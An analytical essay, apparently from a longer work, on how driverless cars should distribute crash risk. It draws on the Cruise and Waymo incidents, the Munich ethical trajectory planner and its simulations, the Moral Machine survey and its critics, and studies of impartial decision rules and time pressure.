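Pulling over was supposed to be a cautious way to put the car in a *minimal risk condition*, which is what engineers call the state a car should reach after a failure or a crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the name is misleading, because the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and another action may be safer.

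The rule to pull over had a good purpose. A car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit by another vehicle or block a fire engine, and Cruise had already been in dispute with the city over cars that obstructed emergency crews. If a cyclist had scraped the car's door and fallen clear, pulling over might well have been right. But pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car. The software had lost track of the woman, and it moved the car without establishing that she wasn't underneath.

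That inference was backwards, because a person's disappearance from the sensors at the moment of impact makes it more likely that they are under the car. One of the car's side cameras also showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them without identifying them. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

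The car was also under no time pressure, since it had already stopped and could have waited for someone to look. Koopman argues that it should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. Those staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over, its default response, and they had no chance to correct it.

The California DMV, which licenses driverless cars in the state, suspended Cruise's permit that month, partly because the car's attempt to pull over had increased the risk of further injury to the woman and Cruise had not disclosed the manoeuvre at their first meeting. In a recall notice posted by NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, Cruise described the car as attempting to pull over instead of "remaining stationary". The recall covered 950 units of the software (NHTSA, 2023).

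Staying put is a better default after hitting a person, but it can also do harm. When the car stopped, one of its tyres was resting on at least one of the woman's legs. Somebody who can see how a person is trapped may have good reason to move a car off them, but the software could not detect how she was trapped, so there was no good reason for it to move the car.

### Asking a human who gets it wrong

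Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary findings on a more recent case, involving a driverless car in Austin, Texas, run by Waymo, Google's sister company. On 12 January 2026 the car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. It prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

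Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles passed the same bus. The car asked a human for help, which the San Francisco car failed to do, but the human's answer was wrong and the car had been right to hesitate. It could have treated the answer as one more piece of evidence and, because the lights were still flashing, stayed where it was and asked again. That would have caused a short delay.

Remote workers are probably not the whole explanation for such errors. Waymo had already issued a software fix to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses, and said it was fully in place by 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025.

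### The objection that a good car never faces a dilemma

Many engineers think that discussions of trolley problems misunderstand how driverless cars work. David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, said in an interview reported in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (August 2026) that journalists and philosophers discuss whether a car should save a mother and child or a group of ten people, but engineers do not. He said a driverless car should never face that choice, because its designers have built it to avoid such situations and never to react too late, as a human might. Caradisiac also reports that Volvo Autonomous Solutions, Volvo's self-driving business, rejects the premise.

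The two crashes partly support him. Neither was strictly a forced choice, because the Tempe car could have braked seconds earlier without seriously endangering anyone, and the San Francisco car could have remained stopped. Neither car's software compared one identified victim with another, so we cannot learn from the crashes whom a car should hit or whether it may put its passengers first. Better software might have prevented the worst harm in both. When Uber ran the Tempe data through a later version, the program recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking in time to avoid her.

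But both cars reacted too late, so Twohig's claim works better as a design goal than as a description. A car also cannot meet that goal alone, because other people's actions may leave it almost no time to react. The woman in San Francisco landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment when a command to brake would have prevented the collision. The car sent the command about half a second later.

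Exponent and Koopman draw different lessons from this. Exponent's analysis for Cruise stresses that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman focuses on the car's earlier behavior. While the woman was crossing the car's own lane, the car more than doubled its speed, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Then, almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software took no account of this danger because it checked only whether either of them would cross the car's own path. Koopman's reading seems more useful to a designer, because a car that slowed when it detected a person stranded in traffic would have depended less on luck later.

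A car's speed can determine the outcome of a crash before the car has any choice to make. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run out between stationary vehicles near a school, causing minor injuries. In a statement printed in *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, the company said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

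If Waymo's figures are right, the car reacted very well and still hit her. The distance a car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed, so a car that braked equally hard from the same spot could have stopped short of her if it had been going just under 16 mph, about 1 mph slower (17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is about 15.9). At 10 mph the margin would have been comfortable, but passengers would have had slower journeys on every such street.

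This is the best reply to Twohig. A car can avoid choosing between victims at the last moment because its designers have already distributed the risk by choosing a speed, a threshold for braking and a default for when the car lacks information. Uber's delay spared the people in the car and behind it some unnecessary emergency stops, but put the people in front of it in more danger. Cruise's rule kept lanes clear but increased the danger to anyone the car had run over without detecting it. Some planning software makes such trade-offs explicit by calculating the risk to each person nearby, but cars without it make them too.

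Twohig could answer that this is ordinary safety engineering, and that calling it a trolley problem makes it sound too exotic. He would have a point about the name, since road authorities make a similar choice whenever they set a speed limit without knowing who will benefit. But road authorities have to answer for the limits they set, and regulators have begun to expect the same of companies. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the Santa Monica car drove cautiously enough for a street near a school, where a crossing guard was on duty and parked cars blocked the view.

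## A motion planner that divides risk instead of choosing a victim

When a driverless car passes between a lorry and a cyclist, moving towards the cyclist raises the cyclist's risk, and moving towards the lorry raises the risk to the car's own passengers. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) describe software designed to make this trade-off in ordinary traffic as well as just before a crash. The Technical University of Munich, where the planner was developed, announced that it distributes risk "rather than operating on an either/or principle" (TUM, 2023), which, if true, might mean that a car never has to choose a victim.

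### How the planner rates a path

Like Winfield's consequence engine, the planner tries out possible actions in a loop:

1. It generates many candidate paths by combining different sideways shifts with different target speeds.
2. For each path, it estimates the risk to every road user it has detected and to the people in the car.
3. It sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above a cap on acceptable risk, and valid.
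4. It takes the best level that contains any paths, gives each of those paths a cost, and follows the cheapest.

In the doctoral dissertation *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) adds that each path covers two seconds and the planner starts again every tenth of a second.

The planner measures each person's risk as the expected harm from a collision. To estimate how likely a collision is, it uses a neural network that predicts each road user's position as a bell-shaped spread around the most likely point, then calculates how much of that spread the car would overlap. Because the risk changes along the path, the planner uses the highest value.

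Harm runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the probability of at least a serious injury, which Geisslinger and his colleagues estimated from US crash records. It depends mainly on how abruptly the crash changes a person's speed. For someone of mass *m*, hit by something of mass *M*, that change is

*M* / (*m* + *M*) × the speed at which the two come together.

If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 m/s and the car's by about 0.5 m/s. The model also assigns more harm to people who aren't inside a vehicle for the same change in speed. It leaves out age, gender and property damage.

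### Four principles and a cap

The cost of a path depends partly on comfort and progress towards the destination, but mostly on how it distributes risk. Geisslinger and colleagues combine four principles:

- The *Bayes principle* favours the lowest average risk.
- The *equality principle* favours the smallest gaps between people's risks.
- The *maximin principle* favours the path on which the greatest possible harm to anyone is smallest, however unlikely that harm is.
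- The *responsibility principle* gives less weight to the risk of someone who created the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

They combine the principles because each can give absurd results alone. In one of Geisslinger's examples, a planner that followed only the equality principle would choose certain, maximum harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them, because the first option puts both at equal risk.

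The responsibility principle seems the hardest to apply with incomplete information. A pedestrian with a responsibility score of 0.5 counts half as much as anyone else in the average. A cyclist who swerves to avoid a vehicle that the car can't detect may look like a rule-breaker. Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing away from a crosswalk in Tempe, might have counted for less. Geisslinger and colleagues keep the score below 1 so that everyone still counts for something, but they leave open how much each violation should raise it.

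The cap may keep a car out of a forced choice. In one simulation, a car came up behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a cap, it overtook. With a cap of one in ten million, it stayed behind the scooter, although the planner had no rule about overtaking. Once the car is in a forced choice and every path exceeds the cap, the planner sets the cap aside, ignores comfort and journey time, and compares the paths by their risk costs alone.

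### Three paths and a doubtful pedestrian

In this invented example, a car has to take one of three paths past a pedestrian. Each path gives the pedestrian and the car's only passenger a different risk of death.

| Path | Pedestrian | Passenger | Total | Higher of the two | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7% | 0% | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 5% | 3% | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 5.5% | 5.5% | 11 | 5.5 | 0 |

A rule that minimises total risk picks A. A rule that minimises the risk to whoever is worst off picks B, and a rule that makes risks as equal as possible picks C. (The worst-off rule here compares risks. The planner's maximin principle compares only harms, and could not separate these paths, because somebody might die on each of them.)

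Path C is worse than B for both people. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, and it is a good reason never to use the equal-risk rule alone.

Now suppose the car's sensor is only 50% sure that the pedestrian exists. The pedestrian's figures halve, but the passenger's stay the same.

| Path | Pedestrian | Passenger | Total | Higher of the two | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5% | 0% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
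| B | 2.5% | 3% | 5.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| C | 2.75% | 5.5% | 8.25 | 5.5 | 2.75 |

The equal-risk rule's choice changes from C to B. If the pedestrian is real, this change lowers the pedestrian's risk by half a percentage point and the passenger's by two and a half. The worst-off rule still selects B, but now to protect the passenger, who has become the one in more danger.

Once the sensor's confidence that the pedestrian is real falls below about 43%, the worst-off rule switches to A, which puts the passenger at no risk and a real pedestrian at 7% risk. Below 25%, all three rules select A. The passenger's existence is never in doubt, so this kind of uncertainty always counts against the person outside, even though none of the rules favours passengers.

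Halving the figures is correct for predicting deaths. If half of such detections are false, path A will kill 3.5 people in every hundred encounters and path B 5.5. Halving them is harder to defend as fair. A false detection benefits no pedestrian, so it can't compensate a real one for being in danger. A designer who cares about equality could compare the two risks as if the pedestrian were certainly there, and use the chance of a false detection only to predict deaths. The passenger would then sometimes run a risk to protect a pedestrian who isn't there, a problem much like the false alarms that worried Uber.

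The Munich planner does not yet deal with this problem. Geisslinger explains that its probabilities cover uncertainty about where people will move, but not about whether the car has detected them correctly.

### What happened in 2,000 simulations

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which did not calculate risk. With equal weights on the principles, the ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but pedestrians and cyclists to much less.

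Geisslinger later repeated the test with weights from a survey and tried three of the principles separately. The table gives the total harm from all simulated crashes. The other road users include pedestrians and cyclists.

| Planner | Own car | Other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
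| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Most of the improvement came from calculating risk at all. Even the selfish planner caused little more than half as much harm as the standard one. Replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one reduced total harm by only 2%, but cut the harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56%.

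Geisslinger correctly describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the car itself, but the car took on only 0.51 more. Harm to people in other vehicles rose about twice as much, from 3.16 to 4.23, calculated by subtracting the figures for pedestrians and cyclists from those for other road users. The case for mixing principles also looks weak here, since the Bayes principle alone did almost as well for pedestrians and cyclists and slightly better overall.

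Adding a cap of one in 100,000 to the ethical planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but a cap ten times stricter reduced it only to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this reversal to the simulation, because the other road users followed fixed tracks and would drive into a car that slowed down. For the same reason, he could not test the responsibility principle. He also did not try the planner in a real vehicle.

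### Risk from the other person's side

Others have since modified or criticised the planner. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) builds on it with an improved network for predicting where road users will go. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) replied to the planner paper in the journal that published it, with *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises the published objection that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other.

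Tolksdorf and colleagues object instead that the planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's point of view. Suppose a driverless car overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot. The planner has the car's exact planned path, but the other driver doesn't know what the car is about to do. They therefore calculate two risks for each pair of road users, one using the car's uncertainty about the other person and one using the other person's likely uncertainty about the car. An *egoistic* planner minimises the first risk, an *altruistic* planner minimises the second, and a *collective* planner minimises their average.

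They ran these planners in 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, merges and on a highway. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.45% to 8.71% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.28%. The altruistic planner produced the most risk overall, because it put so much on the car. In one merge, the collective planner took a narrow gap when the other drivers could easily predict the car's movements, and waited for a wider one when they could not.

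This addresses the possibility, left out of the three-path example, that the pedestrian is just as unsure about the car. But Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, and those road users never reacted to the car. A driver's surprise therefore could not cause a crash in the simulation, so the percentages measure estimated risk, not injuries prevented. Tolksdorf and colleagues also say that the Munich planner ignores differences in how badly a crash would hurt each side. That seems mistaken, because the planner's harm formula depends on each side's mass and protection.

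The same group has worked on making the estimates more accurate. In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they cover each vehicle with overlapping circles and assign a severity to each pair of circles that might touch, so that a front hitting a side door can count as worse than one hitting a rear bumper. The circles extend slightly beyond the vehicles, so the method overestimates the probability of a collision by design. It is fast enough for a car to use while driving.

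Overestimating risk is sensible when the car only needs to keep its distance from everyone, but it can mislead a car that has to compare the risks to different people. In the three-path example, if the car overestimated the pedestrian's risk by more than half and estimated the passenger's correctly, the rule that minimises total risk would switch from A to B.

### How people want risk distributed

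The weights in Geisslinger's later test came from an online survey in which 247 people answered nine questions. Each question offered two ways of distributing risk between two people, and respondents did not know which person they would be. The average weights were 53.5% for the Bayes principle, 34.7% for maximin and 11.7% for equality. Individuals varied widely, and most respondents were men in their twenties. Geisslinger calls the average a compromise rather than a consensus that everyone could accept.

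*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025), a much larger survey, found more agreement. It compared the preferences of almost 11,000 people in eight countries and found them strikingly similar. In every country, the vast majority did not simply minimise the probability of an accident. That seems reasonable, since a rule that only counts accidents treats a dented door the same as a cyclist's death. But people who agree that severity matters may still disagree about how much extra risk a passenger should bear to protect a cyclist.

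People may also want a simpler rule when nobody knows the odds. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (2019), Meder and colleagues asked participants about a car that could stay in its lane and brake or swerve, and might hit someone either way. Their judgements changed considerably with the probabilities when they knew them, and less when they did not. They tended to regard staying in the lane and braking as a reasonable default, even when it did not minimise expected harm. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, cite the study as evidence that people reason about consequences, but the preference for a default suggests that expected consequences do not fully determine their judgements.

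A default manoeuvre of this kind makes the car brake as hard as it can, so it is not an inaction rule. Its advantages are that the car's direction does not depend on whether the estimated probability of a pedestrian is 42% or 44%, and that other road users can predict it. The disadvantage is that the car will sometimes stay on a path despite good evidence that it is the more dangerous one.

### Whether dividing risk removes the dilemma

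TUM's claim is partly right. Geisslinger found that the ethical and selfish planners usually chose nearly identical paths in any one scenario, but across all 2,000 scenarios they caused very different amounts of harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Someone watching a single journey could rarely point to a person the car had sacrificed. Suryana and colleagues, who interviewed 18 specialists, likewise argue that everyday conflicts such as overtaking a cyclist deserve more attention than rare crash dilemmas.

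Geisslinger argues that the planner never faces a dilemma, because it distributes risk in the same way in every situation. This means the software needs no special mode for emergencies, but somebody still has to choose how to distribute the risk by setting the weights.

The two sets of weights used in the simulations lead the car to choose different paths. Leaving out responsibility, and maximin because it is the same for all three paths, a path's score is its average risk times one weight plus the gap between the two people's risks times another. The car takes the path with the lowest score. With equal weights of 1, the scores are 10.5 for A, 6 for B and 5.5 for C, so the car takes C, even though it is riskier than B for both people. With the survey's weights of 0.53 for average risk and 0.12 for the gap, the scores are 2.70, 2.36 and 2.92, so it takes B. If the sensor is only 50% sure that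 the pedestrian is there, the survey's weights give 1.35, 1.52 and 2.52, and the car takes A. If the pedestrian is real, switching from B to A raises their risk of death from 5% to 7% and lowers the passenger's from 3% to zero.

*Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025), a review of Paulo and Kirchmair's book on self-driving cars, quotes their view that the public has to decide whom to save, "like it or not". Choosing the planner's weights is one way of making that decision, though few members of the public would recognise it as such.

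The harm estimates also involve choices. Geisslinger and colleagues say they deliberately avoid judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury. But their scale measures the probability of an injury that is serious *or worse*, so it gives a death no more weight than a serious injury that heals. The car also can't detect how many people are in another vehicle. The bell-shaped spread of predicted positions extends beyond the edge of the road, where a car could not be, and Geisslinger notes that this makes the planner underestimate the probability of a collision on the road.

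Dividing risk works best while there is still time for several outcomes. As a crash gets closer, the predictions narrow and the probabilities move towards 0 or 1. If the car has only two paths left, one certain to kill the pedestrian and the other certain to kill the passenger, then the total risk, the risk to the worst-off person and the gap between the two people's risks are the same on both paths, and none of the three rules can distinguish them. If a third path killed both people, the equal-risk rule would select it. So would the planner's formula with equal weights, which picks the lowest score and would give this path 1, compared with 1.5 for a path that kills only one person. The survey's weights avoid that result but leave the first two paths tied, so the designers would need a tie-break, as Winfield's robot did.

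## The Moral Machine survey and what people choose when not forced

Somebody has to set a motion planner's weights and decide how it breaks ties, and one suggestion is to ask the people who will share the road with it. In June 2016, researchers based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose what a driverless car should do when its brakes have failed and someone will die. They collected about 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors could not answer that the car should ignore who the people were, but many respondents chose that option when other researchers offered it.

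### How the Moral Machine worked

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes sessions of 13 dilemmas. Each dilemma had two pictures, one of the car staying in its lane and one of it swerving. Either choice killed one group of up to five characters and spared another, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. One dilemma was entirely random, and the other twelve tested species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, two for each. The site also varied who would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

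Because so many features changed at once, Awad and colleagues calculated how much each one raised a character's chance of being spared, averaged over all the others. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list the results:

| Preference | Difference in the probability of being spared |
|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
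| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| Higher social status over lower | 0.35 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying in lane over swerving | 0.06 |

In a choice between a young person and an old one, a difference of 0.49 means that visitors spared the young one about three times in four. A difference of 0.06 in favor of inaction means that they kept the car in its lane about 53% of the time.

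Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by how their residents answered. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which is largely Latin American. Respondents from countries with more economic inequality gave more weight to social status.

The visitors had chosen to take part, so they may not represent their countries. They also had far more information than a car would, because the site told them with certainty who was a child and who would die. Awad and colleagues call this certainty technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg between a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown.

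### Adding an option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the format of the Moral Machine created much of the apparent preference for treating people unequally. They asked general policy questions, such as whether self-driving cars should kill children and save elderly people or the reverse. Some respondents could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

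Their first study had 2,352 respondents in the United States and Britain. The second had 843, all American, and worded the third option differently.

| Answer | Two options | Third option, first study | Third option, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save children over the elderly | 96.1% | 22.2% | 38.8% |
| Treat children and the elderly equally | n/a | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Save more lives over fewer | 99.6% | 60.0% | 81.6% |
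| Treat larger and smaller groups equally | n/a | 39.7% | 17.9% |

The wording changed because, in the first study, the equal option was the only one that did not contain the word "kill". Some respondents may have thought that nobody would die if they chose it. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) point out that one could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. They note that the new wording cut support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

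They also defend the two-option format, arguing that anyone who thought age should not count could have chosen by some other feature. If millions of people had done so, the measured effect of age would have been close to zero. This is a good argument that the format did not create the preference for the young, but the format can still make a weak preference look strong. Someone who would rather the car ignored age may save the child when forced to pick, and the Moral Machine then counts that person together with someone who wants cars to identify and protect children. The drop from 96% to 22% or 39% suggests that many people would rather the car ignored age.

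Awad and colleagues had unpublished evidence from a page that visitors could open after the 13 dilemmas. It showed a slider for each preference, which visitors could move to the middle if they thought that feature should not matter. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and legal crossers remained strong. The most common position for gender and fitness was the middle. Visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas, but on the sliders they wanted to treat people of every status equally.

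The sliders started at an estimate of each visitor's preferences, based on the choices they had just made. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. That would make the sliders understate support for equality, just as the missing word "kill" made Bigman and Gray's first study overstate it. The second study is probably the best guide of the three, but a car cannot simply "treat equally" a child and an elderly person when it is about to hit one of them, and respondents had no way of knowing what it would do.

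### Leaving the choice to chance

The car could choose at random. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) describes De Freitas and Cikara's (2021) finding that people were outraged by cars programmed to kill members of a particular social group, even when it was not the group they favoured. Cars that killed at random caused less outrage.

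Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, tested whether people would leave a dilemma to chance when real money was at stake. In a German laboratory, students earned an average of €8.70 by doing a tedious task. One student in each group of four then had to choose between wiping out one other member's earnings, wiping out the remaining two members' earnings, and letting a computer pick between these outcomes with equal probability. Of the 50 students who made this decision, 48% took the money from one person and 46% let the computer pick. When another 52 students made the same decision hypothetically, the figures were 56% and 35%.

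Bodenschatz and colleagues think that random choice becomes more attractive when the consequences are real. They may be right, but each group had about 50 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment is more convincing about motives. The students knew they would learn who had lost the money, so they could not use the computer to avoid finding out. Another 72 students rated the three possible decisions, and 50% judged the random one the most moral, compared with 46% for taking one person's money.

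In online surveys of Americans, Bodenschatz and colleagues described two situations in which people would die. In one, an empty car had to kill either one pedestrian or two. About 68% of 389 respondents wanted it to kill the one, and 31% wanted it to choose randomly. In the other, a hospital algorithm could send its only available specialist to a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85% chance. Of 372 respondents, 51% chose a random draw, 32% chose the patient with the better chance, and 17% chose the younger one.

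Random choice was more popular in the case where it leads to fewer additional deaths. In a hundred crashes like the first, choosing randomly would kill about 50 more people than always hitting the single pedestrian. In a hundred shortages like the second, it would save about 80 patients, only five fewer than always choosing the one more likely to survive. The respondents may not have done this arithmetic, since they also had to weigh age against odds of survival in the hospital case, but the difference in their answers is sensible.

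### Impartiality needs a decision rule

Paulo and colleagues argue that most of these studies conflated impartiality with a *decision rule*. They take their concept of impartiality from the philosopher Bernard Gert and understand it as purely negative, meaning that it only rules out personal characteristics as reasons. A decision rule specifies what the car should do. A programmer who has been told only to make the car impartial still needs a decision rule to write the program.

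Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by swerving into a man. If the car chooses randomly, each has a 50% chance of dying. If it follows an inaction rule, it stays on course and the woman dies. Both rules are impartial because neither takes gender into account, but only the random choice gives the two people equal chances. This is why Paulo and colleagues prefer the word "impartiality" to "equality". A car could also alternate between staying on course and swerving from one crash to the next, or always swerve right.

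On 27 November 2023, 102 participants took a survey on which rules people accept when a self-driving car with faulty brakes must kill one of two people. The choice was between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, or a man and a woman. Each of these three dilemmas came in three versions, and every participant answered all nine. The first two options were always to kill one person or the other. The third was an impartial rule, which was inaction in one version, random choice in another and alternation in the last.

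| Condition | Chose the impartial option |
|---|---|
| All answers | 68% |
| Inaction | 76% |
| Random choice | 67% |
| Alternation | 61% |
| Man or woman | 90% |
| Doctor or homeless person | 74% |
| Child or elderly person | 41% |

Inaction was the most popular rule. Paulo and colleagues find this understandable because inaction involves no deliberate decision to kill someone. They think people like random choice mainly because it is impartial, not because chance itself appeals to them.

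The sample was small, and the 306 answers for each of the three rules came from the same 102 people. Participants never had to choose between the rules. They accepted inaction more often than random choice when each was the only impartial option available, but this does not quite show that they would pick inaction from a full list. Every dilemma had one potential victim on each side, so the survey did not measure how many people would still want inaction if it killed five people instead of one.

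People may care little about whether a car swerves and still accept staying in lane as a way to settle a choice that they think should not depend on gender or status. This may explain why the result differs from that of the Moral Machine, where staying in lane barely mattered. Visitors there could base their decisions on many differences between the characters, and most apparently did. In the new survey, inaction was the way to avoid using those differences.

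The figure for age is harder to reconcile with Bigman and Gray, who found that 61% or 77% favoured treating the young and old equally. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of how the question was asked, since their own participants could see what the car would do. If so, some people who like equal treatment in the abstract dislike it when it means a car might hit a child it could have spared.

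An inaction rule can also lead to avoidable deaths, as another example from Paulo and colleagues shows. A car is about to hit a mother and her child. Swerving left would kill only the child, swerving right would kill only the mother, and going straight on would kill both. The inaction rule is impartial, but following it means going straight on. Choosing randomly among the three options gives an average of 1.33 deaths. A rule to save as many lives as possible requires the car to swerve, but does not determine which way.

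Paulo and colleagues suggest combining rules, so that the car first discards any option that would cause an unnecessary death and then chooses randomly between the two swerves. Exactly one person dies, and the car does not choose that person by age. Inaction could not break the tie here because the first rule has already discarded it, so a designer who wanted to use inaction as a tie-breaker would still need a random choice for cases like this one.

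The order of the rules also matters. If saving the most lives comes first, the car will always kill one person to spare two. Taurek would reject this, and 31% of Bodenschatz and colleagues' respondents did not want it. Most people in these surveys would accept it, but no respondent judged the whole combination of rules.

### Answering against the clock

Visitors to the Moral Machine could take as long as they liked, unlike a driver. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, ran seven studies of whether people answer differently when they have to hurry. In the first, Americans decided whether a car should kill its only passenger or a pedestrian. Those with five seconds to answer sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time, compared with 36.5% for those with 30 seconds.

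The gap was sometimes much larger when there were two passengers. Among participants who imagined being the pedestrian, 4% of those in a hurry chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 60% of the others. However, this study divided only 286 people among six groups. Frank and colleagues conclude that people in a hurry follow a simple rule against harming an innocent pedestrian, but begin to count lives when they have more time.

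The online studies that used time limits have a flaw. The survey software did not enforce the limits, so Frank and colleagues excluded anyone in the hurried group who took well over five seconds and anyone in the slow group who answered within seven. In the first study, this removed 198 of 807 people. The comparison is therefore partly between people who decide quickly and people who decide slowly. For example, someone in the slow group who was certain that a car must never hit a pedestrian might have answered in three seconds and been excluded.

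The seventh study, in a Danish laboratory, avoided this problem because the software enforced limits of five or 60 seconds and Frank and colleagues kept all 128 participants, who made 84 decisions each. As observers, participants with five seconds sacrificed pedestrians 39% of the time, and those with 60 seconds did so 50% of the time. When they imagined being passengers, the figures were 55% and 58%. The effect of time pressure still appeared in this better test, but it was smaller.

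In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (2023), published in the journal *AI and Ethics*, 406 participants each judged eight dilemmas in which a car could continue towards pedestrians or swerve and endanger its passengers. They could also answer "no preference", and they did so 19% of the time. About half had 15 seconds per dilemma, and the rest had no time limit.

| | 15 seconds | No limit |
|---|---|---|
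| Swerve | 64% | 61% |
| Continue | 17% | 20% |
| No preference | 19% | 19% |

The study reports this as confirmation that time pressure makes people more likely to swerve, but the result only just met the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.047), and a difference of three or four points would hardly matter to a designer. Fifteen seconds was also about the average response time in a trial run, so many participants may not have felt hurried. Even so, participants left about 90 of the 1,584 questions unanswered when time ran out, which in a car would have meant failing to decide.

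In *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, Wang, Miller and Zhang also describe earlier findings on time pressure as mixed. None of the time limits in these surveys is nearly as short as a real crash. In *To Brake or Not to Brake?*, a driving simulation in which pedestrians suddenly blocked the road beside a cliff, the whole event lasted 1.81 seconds on average. Only one driver went off the cliff, whereas most participants in the first of Frank and colleagues' studies chose to sacrifice the passenger. However, the drivers thought they were being timed over a lap and may not have realised that braking could not save the pedestrians. Their behaviour is therefore better evidence of their reflexes than of whom they thought a car should spare.

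In Frank and colleagues' first study, the car was heading for the pedestrian, and in their second it was heading for a barrier that would kill the passenger. Participants sacrificed the pedestrian about equally often in both, so they showed no sign of *omission bias*, a preference for inaction that persists even when inaction brings the opposite outcome. Like the weak preference for staying in lane in the Moral Machine survey, this result suggests that inaction has little appeal to people who have already decided whose life to protect.

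### A rule written at leisure for a machine in a hurry

Even if haste changes people's judgements, it is not obvious that a designer should care. We excuse drivers for hurried decisions because they have no time to think, but designers do have time. This is a reason not to hold a car acting in a second to the standard we apply to a driver acting in a second, though one might defend that standard and argue that hurried answers reveal convictions people later talk themselves out of. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair distinguish responding to an emergency from regulating emergencies in advance, and they seem right to argue that regulation calls for different rules. The participants who had five seconds may also have simply failed to notice the second passenger, and a mistake like that should carry no moral weight.

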